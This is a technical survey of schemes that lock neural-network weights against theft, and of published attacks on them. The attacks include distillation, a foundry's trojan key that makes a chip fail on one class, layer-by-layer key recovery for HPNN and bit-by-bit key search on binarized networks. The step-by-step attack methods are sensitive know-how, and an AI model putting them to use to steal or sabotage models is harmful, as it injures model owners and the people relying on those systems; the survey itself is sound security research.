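|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 320 | 98.78% | 86.24% |
| Output layer | 1,290 | 96.04% | 82.15% |
| All five layers | 241,546 | 96.02% | 80.06% |
| None (original, not fine-tuned) | 0 | 99.32% | 91.57% |

Pan and colleagues give no results for a fresh network, but the fully encrypted network is a rough substitute because its weights should be of no use to an attacker. An attacker who fine-tuned a version with only the first layer encrypted recovered 84% of the original network's advantage over this substitute on MNIST and 54% on Fashion-MNIST. The true shares are lower if a fresh network would outperform the fully encrypted one.

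Pan and colleagues also encrypted a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutional filters. After fine-tuning, it scored only 59.17% on Fashion-MNIST, whereas a new network of this type should reach about 80% when trained on 6,000 images. The encrypted weights were apparently such a bad starting point that the attacker would have done better training a new network from scratch.

The output-layer results suggest that the attack was also weaker than it had to be. On MNIST, the copy with four undamaged layers ended up only 0.02 percentage points ahead of the copy with none. An encrypted output layer gives very wrong answers at first, and the training steps that correct them can damage the other layers too. A more careful attacker would freeze the four undamaged layers and train a new output layer, which has only 1,290 parameters.

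The same doubt applies to VGG-16, the larger network they tested. Encrypting its first layer, about 0.01% of the parameters, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.59% to 11.12%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 30.06%. But the attacker had just 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures. On CIFAR-100, that is an average of five pictures for each of the 100 classes, and no fine-tuned copy scored above 6.07%. An attacker with so few examples would struggle with any method that changes all the weights.

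Encrypting only part of a network saves time but leaves the rest exposed to theft. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre, developed a partly encrypted network for industrial machines and identified fine-tuning as a major threat to it. It considered attacks that start from known original weights unlikely to succeed.

A thief may also want to use the network for a different task. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) tests this with networks that work properly only on images transformed with a key. It takes networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tunes them for CIFAR-10, with 25 passes through the data. An unprotected network reached 90.60% accuracy, networks locked with one transformation reached 83.46% to 86.18%, and a network locked with three reached 71.10%.

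Comparison with the unprotected network shows that a lock using a single transformation accounted for 4 to 7 percentage points of the loss. The thief could still use most of what the network had learned about images in general. However, the paper's baseline accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 95.45%, which is higher than that of any of the fine-tuned networks. Someone with enough data and time to reach that baseline would have no reason to steal these models.

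### Cutting out the locked neurons

An attacker can also prune the neurons that depend on the key and retrain the rest. How well this works should depend on how much of the network the key affects. A large network might still work without the few dozen neurons that an HPNN key protects, but the attacker would have to identify them. Pruning is useless against Deep-Lock because the key affects every weight. It is also a poor way to undo filter swaps, because all the filters are intact and only their order is wrong.

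In *EdgePro*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took pruning into account when they designed a lock for small devices. The owner randomly picks a few "authorization neurons" in each layer. When an authorised device runs the model, it replaces these neurons' outputs with secret constants, called locking values, and multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor.

The owner trains the network to work only when the locking values are in place. The network learns from half of the training pictures with correct labels and the locking values in place, and from the other half with wrong labels and the authorization neurons running normally. A thief who runs the model without the secrets therefore gets a network trained to give wrong answers. The legitimate user loses about 1% in accuracy.

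Chen and colleagues report that EdgePro is robust against pruning, fine-tuning and attempts to work out the secrets. They choose the authorization neurons at random to make them unpredictable. Ordinary pruning removes the neurons that seem least useful, which are not necessarily the ones with locking values.

The positions of these neurons matter because the rest of the key is simple. A locking value is the same for every input, so its effect on the next layer is also constant. Suppose an authorization neuron has a locking value of 4 and a neuron in the next layer gives it a weight of 0.5. It always contributes 2, so an attacker could delete the authorization neuron and add 2 to the other neuron's bias. The attacker could likewise multiply the next layer's weights by the scale factor, producing an ordinary network that works without a key. An attacker who had found the authorization neurons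 would only need to estimate the biases and scale factors from labelled data, which is a much smaller task than learning all the weights.

### Passports

In 2019, Fan and co-authors proposed another kind of key, a "passport", which is a set of secret inputs to "passport layers" built into the network. Chen and colleagues note that these layers can paralyse the network when an unauthorised person uses it.

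In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a value $u$ at every position in the image. A passport layer adjusts it to

$$s\,u + t,$$

where $s$ is a scale and $t$ is an offset. To find them, the device runs the secret inputs through the layer's own filters and averages the results. The owner trains the network with the passport in place, so later layers expect values adjusted in this way. A wrong passport gives the wrong scale and offset for every filter.

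The passport may contain thousands of numbers, but the network only uses the scales $s$ and offsets $t$, which stay the same for every picture. A layer with 256 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in 256 channels, has 589,824 weights and only 512 scales and offsets. The thief already has the weights and, with some labelled pictures, can find the scales and offsets by training.

This gives the thief a usable model but not a passport, which owners also use to prove that a model is theirs. In 2023, researchers forged working passports by substituting layers. They added trainable layers that convert the output of a made-up passport into the scales and offsets that the network needs. Once a thief has a working passport, the owner's passport is no longer enough to prove who made the model.

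### Copying a working device

A thief with an oracle can ignore the locked weights and distil the oracle's answers into a new network, which does not need the same weights or even the same architecture. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* that distillation makes a key the wrong defence for a network.

Grailoo and colleagues first asked whether locking a single layer would help. They hid one layer's weights and had the attacker replace them by querying the oracle. They report accuracy divided by the number of parameters in the layer, so multiplying by that number recovers the accuracy. For a small MNIST network with an output layer of about 1,000 weights, the ratio was 0.0960, so the attacker's copy scored about 96% or 97%, compared with 97.42% for the original. The same calculation for Fashion-MNIST gives about 84% or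 85%, compared with 88.41%. These figures assume 60,000 queries.

They found no way to lock enough weights to stop distillation while keeping the overhead reasonable. They object partly that a lock like HPNN has to store both $w$ and $-w$ for each weight. This overstates the overhead, because HPNN can flip the sign of a neuron's result with one XOR gate. Their main point still holds, though, since distillation works however small the lock's overhead is.

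Their alternative is to make the chip's answers less useful for training. A classifier gives each of its $C$ classes a score $s_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j}}.$$

The probabilities of the losing classes help a thief train a new network. If a chip gives a picture of a shirt an 85% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat, the new network learns that the picture looks somewhat like a coat. Grailoo and colleagues tried to degrade this information by truncating the scores, which the chip normally stores with 16 bits, to as few as five. They also tried truncating the probabilities and reporting only the top one or top three.

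The tests covered five small networks, and the attacker could query the oracle with the entire dataset. Truncating the scores lowered the accuracy of the stolen copies by at least 15%, and by at least 40% for one network that reads house numbers. With five-bit scores, the owner also lost 1% to 7% in accuracy. The defence needs no key and slightly reduces the size of the circuit.

Reporting only the top class or top three barely helped, and the thief's copies were more accurate than under any other defence. This result also undermines the recommended defence, truncating the scores. Truncation mostly leaves the top class unchanged, because otherwise the chip would be useless to its owner. A thief who notices that the scores are unreliable can train only on the top class. That provides almost the same information as a chip that reports only the top class, which was enough for a good copy. The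 large drops in accuracy therefore apply to thieves who trust the truncated scores.

Distillation needed fairly few queries in these tests. The copies stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 queries on MNIST, 2,000 to 5,000 on Fashion-MNIST and fewer than 2,000 on the house numbers. But these datasets are small and public, so anyone can download the correct labels and train a network without an oracle. Distillation is a greater threat to a model whose training data is private, provided the thief can find suitable inputs.

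### Wrong keys chosen to do harm

An attacker can use a wrong key to sabotage a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*. In their attack, the designer has locked the accelerator chip to protect it from the foundry, and the customer may load an ordinary model onto it.

Many such chips would use SAT-resistant locks. Liu (2020) had found in *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security* that these locks inject too few errors to disrupt a neural network. Xu and colleagues realised that a few errors could be enough if the attacker chooses where they occur.

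In one attack scenario, a dishonest foundry makes extra chips, activates them with a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them. A chip with this "trojan key" processes most inputs correctly but fails on one class. For example, a face-recognition system might work for everyone except one person.

The lock they consider adds a large error to a neuron's output whenever its value falls in a narrow range, and the key sets the position of that range. The attacker looks for a range that the chosen class often triggers and other classes rarely do. To find it, the attacker:

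1. Gives pictures from the chosen class false labels.
2. Freezes all the model's weights and treats the key as the only number that training can change.
3. Trains the key until the network gets the chosen class wrong as often as possible.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because they can read each neuron's inputs and outputs from a working chip with an open scan chain. Xu and colleagues write that the attacker has no training data, but the method requires some example inputs.

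They simulated the attack on three networks, each with one randomly chosen neuron running on locked hardware. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the class they attacked.

| Network | Dataset | Attack on class 1 | Attack on class 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | MNIST | −37.4 | −41.9 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | −50.6 | −65.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 | −69.5 | −78.6 |

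On ResNeXt29, the largest network, accuracy fell by an average of 74 points on the attacked class and 1.7 points on the other classes. Using the same locked hardware for three or five of its neurons made no difference. On the smallest network, the attack affected other classes more. When Xu and colleagues attacked the digit 1, accuracy on the digit 9 fell by 22 points.

These are large effects for a single neuron, given that reversing 64 signs did not harm an 18-layer HPNN classifier. The size of the error probably explains the difference. Reversing a sign produces a value of ordinary size or zero, whereas the simulated lock injects a large error that can overwhelm the other neurons. A lock that causes smaller errors would give the attacker less information.

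The attacker also had little control over which wrong answer the network gave. Xu and colleagues tried to make ResNet18 mistake the chosen class for a particular other class, but raised the chance of that mistake by only 1.15 percentage points on average. The key determines when an error occurs but not how large it is. An intruder could use such a chip to avoid being recognised, but could not rely on being mistaken for an authorised person.

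A buyer could have noticed the sabotage in these tests, because losing 74 points on one of ten equally common classes and 1.7 on each of the others lowers overall accuracy by about 9 points. In a face-recognition system with thousands of people, a failure on one of them would hardly change overall accuracy, so the buyer would have to check accuracy for each person.

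## Recovering the key from a locked network, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Li and colleagues at Northwestern University published an attack that recovers the key of an HPNN model, in which each key bit decides whether the hardware reverses the sign of a neuron's value. Earlier attacks had done poorly. HPNN's designers reported that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computation than training a new network, and a genetic algorithm that searched for the key produced copies with low accuracy.

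The attacker has the published weights and uses a licensed device as the oracle, which returns a score or probability for every class. Li described an early version of the attack in a 2023 dissertation, which includes measurements missing from the paper.

### Why a SAT solver is not enough

A locked network's outputs give an attacker plenty of information about the key. A single output from a ten-class classifier consists of ten fractional numbers, which could in principle be enough to identify a 64-bit key. The hard part is computing which key matches that output.

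The SAT attack on circuits works with true-or-false variables, but a network calculates with fractions. To describe a network, a solver needs a mixed-integer problem, which combines yes-or-no choices with ordinary numbers. Take a neuron with value $z$ and output $y$. Let $a$ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and let $M$ be a number larger than $z$ can ever be, whatever its sign. The ReLU then becomes four conditions:

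$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le z + M(1-a), \quad y \le Ma.$$

If $a$ is 1, $y$ must equal $z$, and if $a$ is 0, $y$ must be 0. The solver may have to try both values of $a$ for many neurons, and each choice affects every later layer.

The SAT attack also adds a fresh copy of the locked design to the problem after every query. AlexNet, an image classifier that Li and colleagues tested, has 716,554 neurons, so 100 queries would add more than 70 million yes-or-no choices. They conclude that solving for the whole key at once is infeasible. Their attack recovers the key one layer at a time and, where possible, one bit at a time.

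### Finding where a neuron switches on

A neuron's critical points form a boundary between the inputs on which it is active and those on which it outputs zero. In a network with two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line. The boundaries of deeper neurons bend wherever they cross those of earlier neurons. The network's output changes at a constant rate as the input moves between boundaries, and this rate changes abruptly when the input crosses one.

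Reversing a neuron's sign swaps its active and inactive sides but leaves the boundary in place. Li and colleagues prove that a neuron's boundary depends on the weights up to and including its own layer and on the key bits of earlier layers, but not on the key bits of its own layer. An attacker can therefore calculate every boundary in the first hidden layer without knowing any of the key. Once the attacker has all the key bits for that layer, they can calculate the boundaries in the second layer, and so on through the network.

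To find a critical point, the attacker draws a random line through input space and calculates $z$ at points along it. When $z$ is negative at one point and positive at the next, the boundary lies between them. The attacker checks the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. Twenty repetitions shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. This search uses only the published weights, so it needs no queries to the oracle.

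### Reading one key bit

Suppose a protected neuron has one input and the value $z = x - 1$. Its critical point is $x = 1$. The table shows the neuron's output at this point and a small step to either side.

| Input $x$ | $z$ | Output if the key bit is 0 | Output if the key bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The attacker can see only the network's final output, not this neuron's. Suppose the rest of the network doubles the neuron's output and adds 5. If the key bit is 1, the oracle returns 5.2 for the input 0.9, and 5 for both 1.0 and 1.1, so only the downward step from 1.0 changes the output. If the key bit is 0, only the upward step does. The attacker can therefore tell the key bit from which step changes the output, without knowing how later layers treat the neuron.

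In a real network, a careless step changes many neurons at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with values

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

At the input (0.7, 0.3), $z_1$ is 0 and $z_2$ is 0.4. Raising only $x_1$ would change both values. Raising both inputs by 0.05 raises $z_1$ by 0.1 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged, so any change in the oracle's output must come from the first neuron.

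For a deeper layer, the attacker first works out how small changes in the input affect that layer. Near the critical point, the earlier layers act like a single matrix $\hat A$, which the attacker gets by multiplying their weight matrices together after applying the known key bits and replacing the rows of inactive neurons with zeros. The attacker then looks for a direction $v$ such that

$$\hat A v = e_j,$$

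where $e_j$ has a 1 in the position of the target neuron and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary least-squares software solves this equation. The attacker queries the oracle at the critical point $x$, at $x + \varepsilon v$ and at $x - \varepsilon v$, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to avoid crossing any other boundary. A change on the plus side means that the bit is 0, and a change on the minus side means that it is 1.

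Sometimes neither step changes the output. A change can reach the output only through an unbroken chain of active neurons in the later layers. Modern networks almost always have such a chain because each neuron feeds many others. If there isn't one, the attacker tries another critical point.

### When one neuron cannot move alone

The equation for $v$ has no solution if the layer has more neurons than the attacker can control independently. With two inputs and three neurons whose values are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the attacker cannot change the third value while holding the other two fixed. The same problem arises whenever a layer is wider than an earlier one. Inactive neurons make the problem worse because they pass on zero whatever the attacker does. If a layer receives 256 numbers and half of them are stuck at zero, the attacker can move its values in at most 128 independent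 directions.

Cryptographers had faced the same problem when they tried to extract networks starting with none of the weights. By 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could recover a neuron's weights from an oracle up to an unknown multiple, but not always the sign of that multiple. For wide layers they had to try every combination of signs, of which there are $2^{256}$ for 256 neurons. The HPNN key consists of exactly these signs, so a thief with the published weights has only the signs left to find, as in this earlier attack.

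Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to recover the signs efficiently. Their "neuron wiggle" takes the step that moves the target neuron the most, and the opposite step, without holding the other neurons still. It compares the two output changes and decides each sign by majority vote over about 200 critical points. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their methods found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test assumed the attacker already had the weights up to sign, so it amounts to an attack on HPNN with a key bit on every neuron.

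Li and colleagues use training to find the bits that the single-neuron test misses. They replace each unknown sign with a number $s$ between −1 and 1, so that the neuron's value becomes $sz$. They query the oracle on random inputs and adjust the values of $s$ until the copy's outputs match the oracle's as closely as possible. The published weights and the known key bits stay fixed. After training, the key bit is probably 0 if $s$ is positive and 1 if it is negative. The training adjusts at most a few hundred numbers instead of millions, so it needs few examples.

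### Checking a layer and correcting mistakes

Training can get a few bits wrong, and one mistake would spoil the attack on every later layer. Li and colleagues check each layer using the boundaries of the next one. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ differ unless $z$ is zero, a wrong bit changes what the next layer receives on almost every input, which moves that layer's boundaries.

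To check a layer's recovered bits, the attacker uses them to calculate a critical point for each neuron in the next layer, then queries the oracle at several points close by. If the outputs don't all fit one linear function, a boundary crosses that small region, as predicted. Wrong bits would almost never lead to a correct prediction, because the input space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The layer passes if the predictions are right for most neurons. The last hidden layer has no ReLU layer after it, but by then no other bits are missing, so the attacker can compare the copy's outputs directly with the oracle's.

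If a layer fails the check, the attacker flips one bit at a time, starting with the bits whose $s$ was closest to zero, and checks again. If no single flip works, the attacker tries pairs, then triples, and so on. In Li's 2023 tests, training never left more than three wrong bits in a layer. A layer with 64 key bits has 43,744 combinations of one, two or three bits, a tiny share of its $2^{64}$ possible keys.

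Li and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, because each failed check rules out one setting of the layer's key bits. But a layer with $m$ key bits has $2^m$ settings, so in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with $m$. They also state as a theorem that the final key is always correct. Their proof assumes that the check never accepts a wrong key, although the check is a majority vote on sampled points. It accepted no wrong keys in their experiments.

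### Results on four networks

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested the attack on four networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers; LeNet, a small convolutional network; an 18-layer ResNet; and a vision transformer with 12 attention blocks. The first two classified MNIST digits, and the others classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They locked each network with keys of three different lengths and attacked it on a workstation with one graphics card. For comparison, they tried to learn the whole key at once by training, without the single-neuron test or the layer checks. The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases.

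| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, random keys | Key bits found by training alone | Full attack, seconds | Full attack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100% | 0.18 | 156 |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 0.25 | 252 |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100% | 6.48 | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 7.49 | 1,262 |
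| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10.02 | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 256 | 17,296 |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 | 28,096 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 954 | 12,864 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 | 18,912 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 | 95,808 |

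The MLP is the easiest target because its layers shrink from 784 inputs to 256 neurons and then 64, so the single-neuron test finds every bit. Its query counts fit a formula of three queries per key bit plus 60. Li and colleagues note that the best earlier attack that worked without published weights needed more than two million queries to partly reconstruct a network of under 1,000 neurons.

The number of queries grows faster on the large networks. Lengthening the ResNet key by 53%, from 128 to 196 bits, more than quadruples it. Checking layers and correcting errors, the steps with the exponential worst case, took most of the time on these networks. The longest attack still took less than two hours.

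A key's security could depend as much on how its bits are distributed across layers as on how many bits it has. Li and colleagues divided each key equally among the layers they locked. If 196 bits are spread over 14 layers, each layer has only 16,384 possible settings, and an attacker could try them all. Li's 2023 test on AlexNet was harder in this respect because it put 128 bits in each of two layers. That attack also recovered the whole key, in about 14 minutes and 15,258 queries.

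The lock barely protected ResNet and the vision transformer even before the attack. Random wrong keys lowered ResNet's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points and the transformer's by at most 0.9, so a thief would have needed the key only to get an exact copy.

AlexNet also tolerated wrong keys, with an accuracy of at least 91.0% compared with 91.7% for the right key. Li attributes this to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. It probably also matters that the 256 key bits affect fewer than one in 2,500 of AlexNet's neurons. Training alone still found 97.2% of those bits. A wrong bit can slightly shift the scores, which the attacker sees, even when the winning class stays the same.

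When the lock works, a few wrong key bits can make a copied MLP much less accurate. With a 128-bit key, training alone found 87.6% of the bits, leaving 16 wrong, and the resulting copy was only 58.5% accurate.

### Does the attack cover every variant?

Li and colleagues conclude that HPNN and all the variants they can foresee are insecure. They consider three changes a designer might make, but argue from the mathematics and report no experiments on them.

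The designer could replace the sign reversal with another operation, such as multiplying the neuron's value by 3 when the key bit is 1. Because the ReLU of $3z$ is three times the ReLU of $z$, this has the same effect as tripling the weights that the next layer gives this neuron. This moves the next layer's boundaries, so the attacker can look for them where they would be for each value of the bit. The designer could also let each key bit change a single weight or bias, but that moves the neuron's own boundary, which is even easier to detect. If the key bit changes $x - 1$ to $x + 1$, the boundary is at either 1 or −1, and a few queries near each point show which.

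The third change is to lock convolutional layers. Each key bit then affects only one filter or one region of the image, so the attacker can work on a small part of the layer at a time. The lock is also weaker there. In the 2023 tests, 64 key bits lowered LeNet's accuracy by 4.7% when placed in its convolutional layers and by 49.1% when placed in its fully connected layers.

These arguments are convincing for ReLU networks whose devices return precise scores, but the attack depends on both conditions. Smooth activation functions have no sharp corner for the attacker to find, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their method does not extend to such functions. Li and colleagues tested a vision transformer with ReLUs, but the standard version uses a smooth function. An attacker could still learn a smooth network's key by training, but training found only about 55% of the bits on the vision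 transformer, and checking one layer at a time would no longer work.

Changing the ReLU only slightly gives less protection. A PReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a slope $r$, usually between 0 and 1, instead of setting them to zero. A step to either side of a critical point then changes the output, but the step on the active side changes it $1/r$ times as much, so the attacker can compare the two changes. The comparison becomes difficult when $r$ is close to 1. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found that the neuron wiggle failed much more often when every slope in a layer exceeded 0.9, but it presents another method that needs far fewer critical points.

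A device could also return only the winning class. Several 2026 papers extract networks from such labels without the weights. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports that existing methods can get many signs wrong in deep layers, and that correcting them can take exponential time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) could not recover every sign in the deep layers of a fully connected network, but calls the task straightforward for convolutional networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) succeeded on networks with up to six hidden layers, though each layer had only 16 neurons. A thief who has HPNN's published weights has an easier problem because only the signs are missing, but would still need many more queries than with full scores.

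Li cautions that the attack assumes the device calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while many accelerators now use 16 or even 8 bits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can hide the effect of a small step. The attacker could take larger steps but might then cross another neuron's boundary.

In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues recommend a design that might resist the attack. It places key bits in the accelerator's arithmetic units, where the bits would depend more on one another and affect the output more strongly. They leave this design to future work, so their conclusion is best read as covering locks in which each key bit changes one neuron, weight or filter. It does not cover Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight and so prevents the attacker from calculating any boundaries.

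### A network keyed by its own chip

In 2025, researchers in Bangalore broke a different kind of lock without an oracle. The lock protects binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. These networks suit small devices because their arithmetic is simple. Some accelerators store the weights as resistances in a grid of memory cells and do the multiplication inside the grid. The memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so a thief with the device can read the weights with microscopic probes. Decrypting the weights before each use would undo the savings from calculating inside the memory.

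Gokulnath Rajendran (2025), in *Secure Computing Systems using Emerging Technologies*, describes two ways to scramble the weights so that the device never has to unscramble them in memory. Like the lock of Pan and colleagues, both derive their key from manufacturing differences between chips, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device regenerates the key when it runs the model instead of storing it permanently.

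In the first method, inversion, a key bit of 1 reverses the sign of every weight in a row or column of the grid. In the second, a key bit of 1 swaps two neighbouring columns, each holding one neuron's weights, along with the neurons' thresholds. If the first two key bits are 1 and 0, columns 1, 2, 3, 4 become 2, 1, 3, 4. The device corrects the results after each layer, which increases its power use by less than 1%.

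The swaps reduce accuracy only moderately. The network classifies MNIST digits with 96.74% accuracy. Without the key, accuracy is 52.96% when all three layers are scrambled and 94.57% when only the third is. Rajendran argues that the scheme's security depends on the key, not on how far accuracy falls. The key has 256 bits for each of the three layers, so a thief who tried every key would face $2^{768}$ possibilities.

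In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025), Basak, Patil and colleagues avoided this search by guessing the key one bit at a time. The attacker has the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled pictures, and starts with a key of all zeros. For each bit, the attacker measures the network's accuracy with the bit set to 0 and to 1, and keeps the better value. Further passes can correct earlier choices. One pass through 256 bits takes 512 accuracy measurements, and doubling the key length only doubles that number.

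Basak and colleagues also tried setting several bits together, in case the right value of one depends on its neighbours. With blocks of $G$ bits, the attacker tests all $2^G$ combinations in each block, for a total of

$$2^G \times \frac{256}{G}$$

measurements. This comes to 1,024 for blocks of four and 8,192 for blocks of eight. The results are averages over 100 random keys, or ten for the largest blocks. The unlocked network scored 96.45%.

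| Method | Key bits recovered | Accuracy of the copy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| Blocks of 4 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| Blocks of 8 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

Testing more combinations hardly helped. About 35 to 40 bits remained wrong, yet the copy's accuracy was within three percentage points of the original's. On the HPNN-locked MLP, a similar share of wrong bits lowered accuracy by about 40 points. The bits this search gets wrong tend to have little effect on accuracy, so a thief doesn't need to recover them.

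Basak and colleagues simplified the design by using the same key for all three layers, which made the attack easier. Rajendran's design uses a different key for each layer. With a shared key, each bit controls three swaps. A random key makes about 128 swaps in each layer and lowered accuracy by 38 points, so a typical bit changes accuracy by 0.3 points, or 15 of the 5,000 pictures. With separate keys, a bit for the third layer would change it by about 0.017 points, less than one picture. An attacker would then get many third-layer bits wrong, but even a random key for that layer lowers accuracy by only about two points.

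As a baseline, Basak and colleagues trained a new binarized network on the same 5,000 pictures, and it reached only 59% accuracy. This comparison makes the attack look more valuable to a pirate than it is, because a pirate could instead train an ordinary small convolutional network on 5,000 MNIST digits and score above 95%. The experiment is stronger evidence about the key's security, because the attack recovered most of the 256 bits in minutes without an oracle or access to the PUF.

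Basak and colleagues did not attack inversion, and their method might fail against it. Inverting all three layers leaves accuracy at 10% to 11%, about the same as random guessing. Correcting one bit out of hundreds would probably not raise it measurably, so the search would start with nothing to guide it. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) combines inversion with swapping and reports accuracies of 7.66% to 13.3% without the key, but does not test whether an attacker could recover the key. Low accuracy would not stop an attacker who has an oracle, since HPNN's wrong keys also reduced the MLP to random guessing.

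### Testing bits one at a time

Both attacks succeed because the attacker can learn about one key bit without knowing most of the others. The attacker moves a single neuron and observes the oracle's output in HPNN, or undoes a single swap and measures the accuracy in the swapping scheme.

Goldstein and colleagues tried a similar search on their own filter-swapping lock, but the search got stuck because one filter can belong to several pairs. In Rajendran's scheme, each column belongs to only one pair, so undoing a swap always returns two neurons to their original positions.

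Circuit locks had the same weakness. Sisejkovic and colleagues explain that SnapShot can predict key bits separately because inserting a key gate changes only a small part of the circuit. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020), a report on a logic-locking contest, describes another attack that works out key bits one or two at a time without an oracle.

To prevent such attacks, a designer has to make large groups of key bits depend on one another. Groups of eight would raise the number of tests needed for a 256-bit key only from 512 to 8,192, while groups of 64 would raise it to about $7 \times 10^{19}$. The bits also have to remain dependent when an attacker can choose the inputs. HPNN's bits interact strongly in their effect on accuracy, but an attacker can still separate them at a critical point. *LLA*, a 2025 lock for generative models by Li and colleagues, adds a secret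 rearrangement of the neurons, so that an attacker no longer knows which weights belong to which position.

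## Secret permutations in language models, 2025 to 2026

As with the larger image networks, a sign-flipping key does little damage to a large language model because many of its neurons are redundant. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that deleting a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B lowered its performance only slightly, and that more than 95% of the feed-forward neurons in OPT-175B are inactive when the model runs. When they locked four language models with HPNN's method, wrong keys reduced performance only slightly in most tests.

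The lock LLA (December 2025) targets the few neurons that are essential to a language model. The key is a permutation that sets the order in which these neurons' values reach the next layer.

### Finding the neurons that matter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called features. The features pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part computes

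$$Y = \sigma(X W^{\text{up}})\, W^{\text{down}}.$$

Each row of $X$ holds one token's features. The matrix $W^{\text{up}}$ turns them into a longer list with one value per neuron. $\sigma$ is an activation function such as the ReLU, and $W^{\text{down}}$ combines the neurons' outputs into a new set of features. Minitron 8B, one of the tested models, has 4,096 features per token and 16,384 neurons in each feed-forward part.

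A few features, called outliers, take values far larger than the rest. According to a study of Llama-7B that Li and colleagues cite, suppressing the six largest outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. LLA protects the neurons that produce outliers. To find them, the owner:

1. Runs random inputs through the model and lists the output features whose average size is more than five times the mean.
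2. Scores each neuron $j$ by its average output size $\bar u_j$ and the weights that connect it to the listed features $O$:

$$s_j = \bar u_j \sum_{i \in O} \left|W^{\text{down}}_{j,i}\right|.$$

3. Protects the neurons with the highest scores.

All the neurons LLA protects are in one block, the first in which outliers appear. This was the first or second block in the models tested. Outliers usually stay in the same feature positions from one block to the next, so if LLA locked a later block, an attacker could learn about it from an earlier unlocked one.

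### Rotating and shuffling

If the owner simply shuffled these neurons, an attacker could switch them off one at a time, see which ones affected the output most, and try different positions for only those few. If three neurons in a group of 16 matter, there are 3,360 ways to place them, compared with 21 trillion orders for the whole group. LLA prevents this by mixing the neurons' outputs before shuffling them:

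$$Y = \sigma(X W^{\text{up}} P)\, R\, K\, (K^\top R^\top P^\top W^{\text{down}}).$$

- $P$ is a permutation matrix that moves the $n$ protected neurons to the front of the list.
- $R$ mixes the first $n$ outputs and leaves the others alone. It does this with a Hadamard matrix $H$, whose entries are all $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ and whose rows are at right angles to one another. The owner also gives some columns of $H$ random sign changes.
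- $K$ is the key. It reorders the $n$ mixed values within groups, normally of 16.
- $K^\top$, $R^\top$ and $P^\top$ are the transposes, which undo the three operations.

The function $\sigma$ acts on each value separately, so $P$ can reorder the values before or after $\sigma$ with the same result. Each matrix then cancels with its transpose, so the formula gives the same output as the original.

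The owner multiplies $W^{\text{up}}$ by $P$ in advance and merges the three transposes into $W^{\text{down}}$. The device computes

$$Y = \sigma(X \tilde W^{\text{up}})\, R\, K\, \tilde W^{\text{down}},$$

in which only $K$ is secret.

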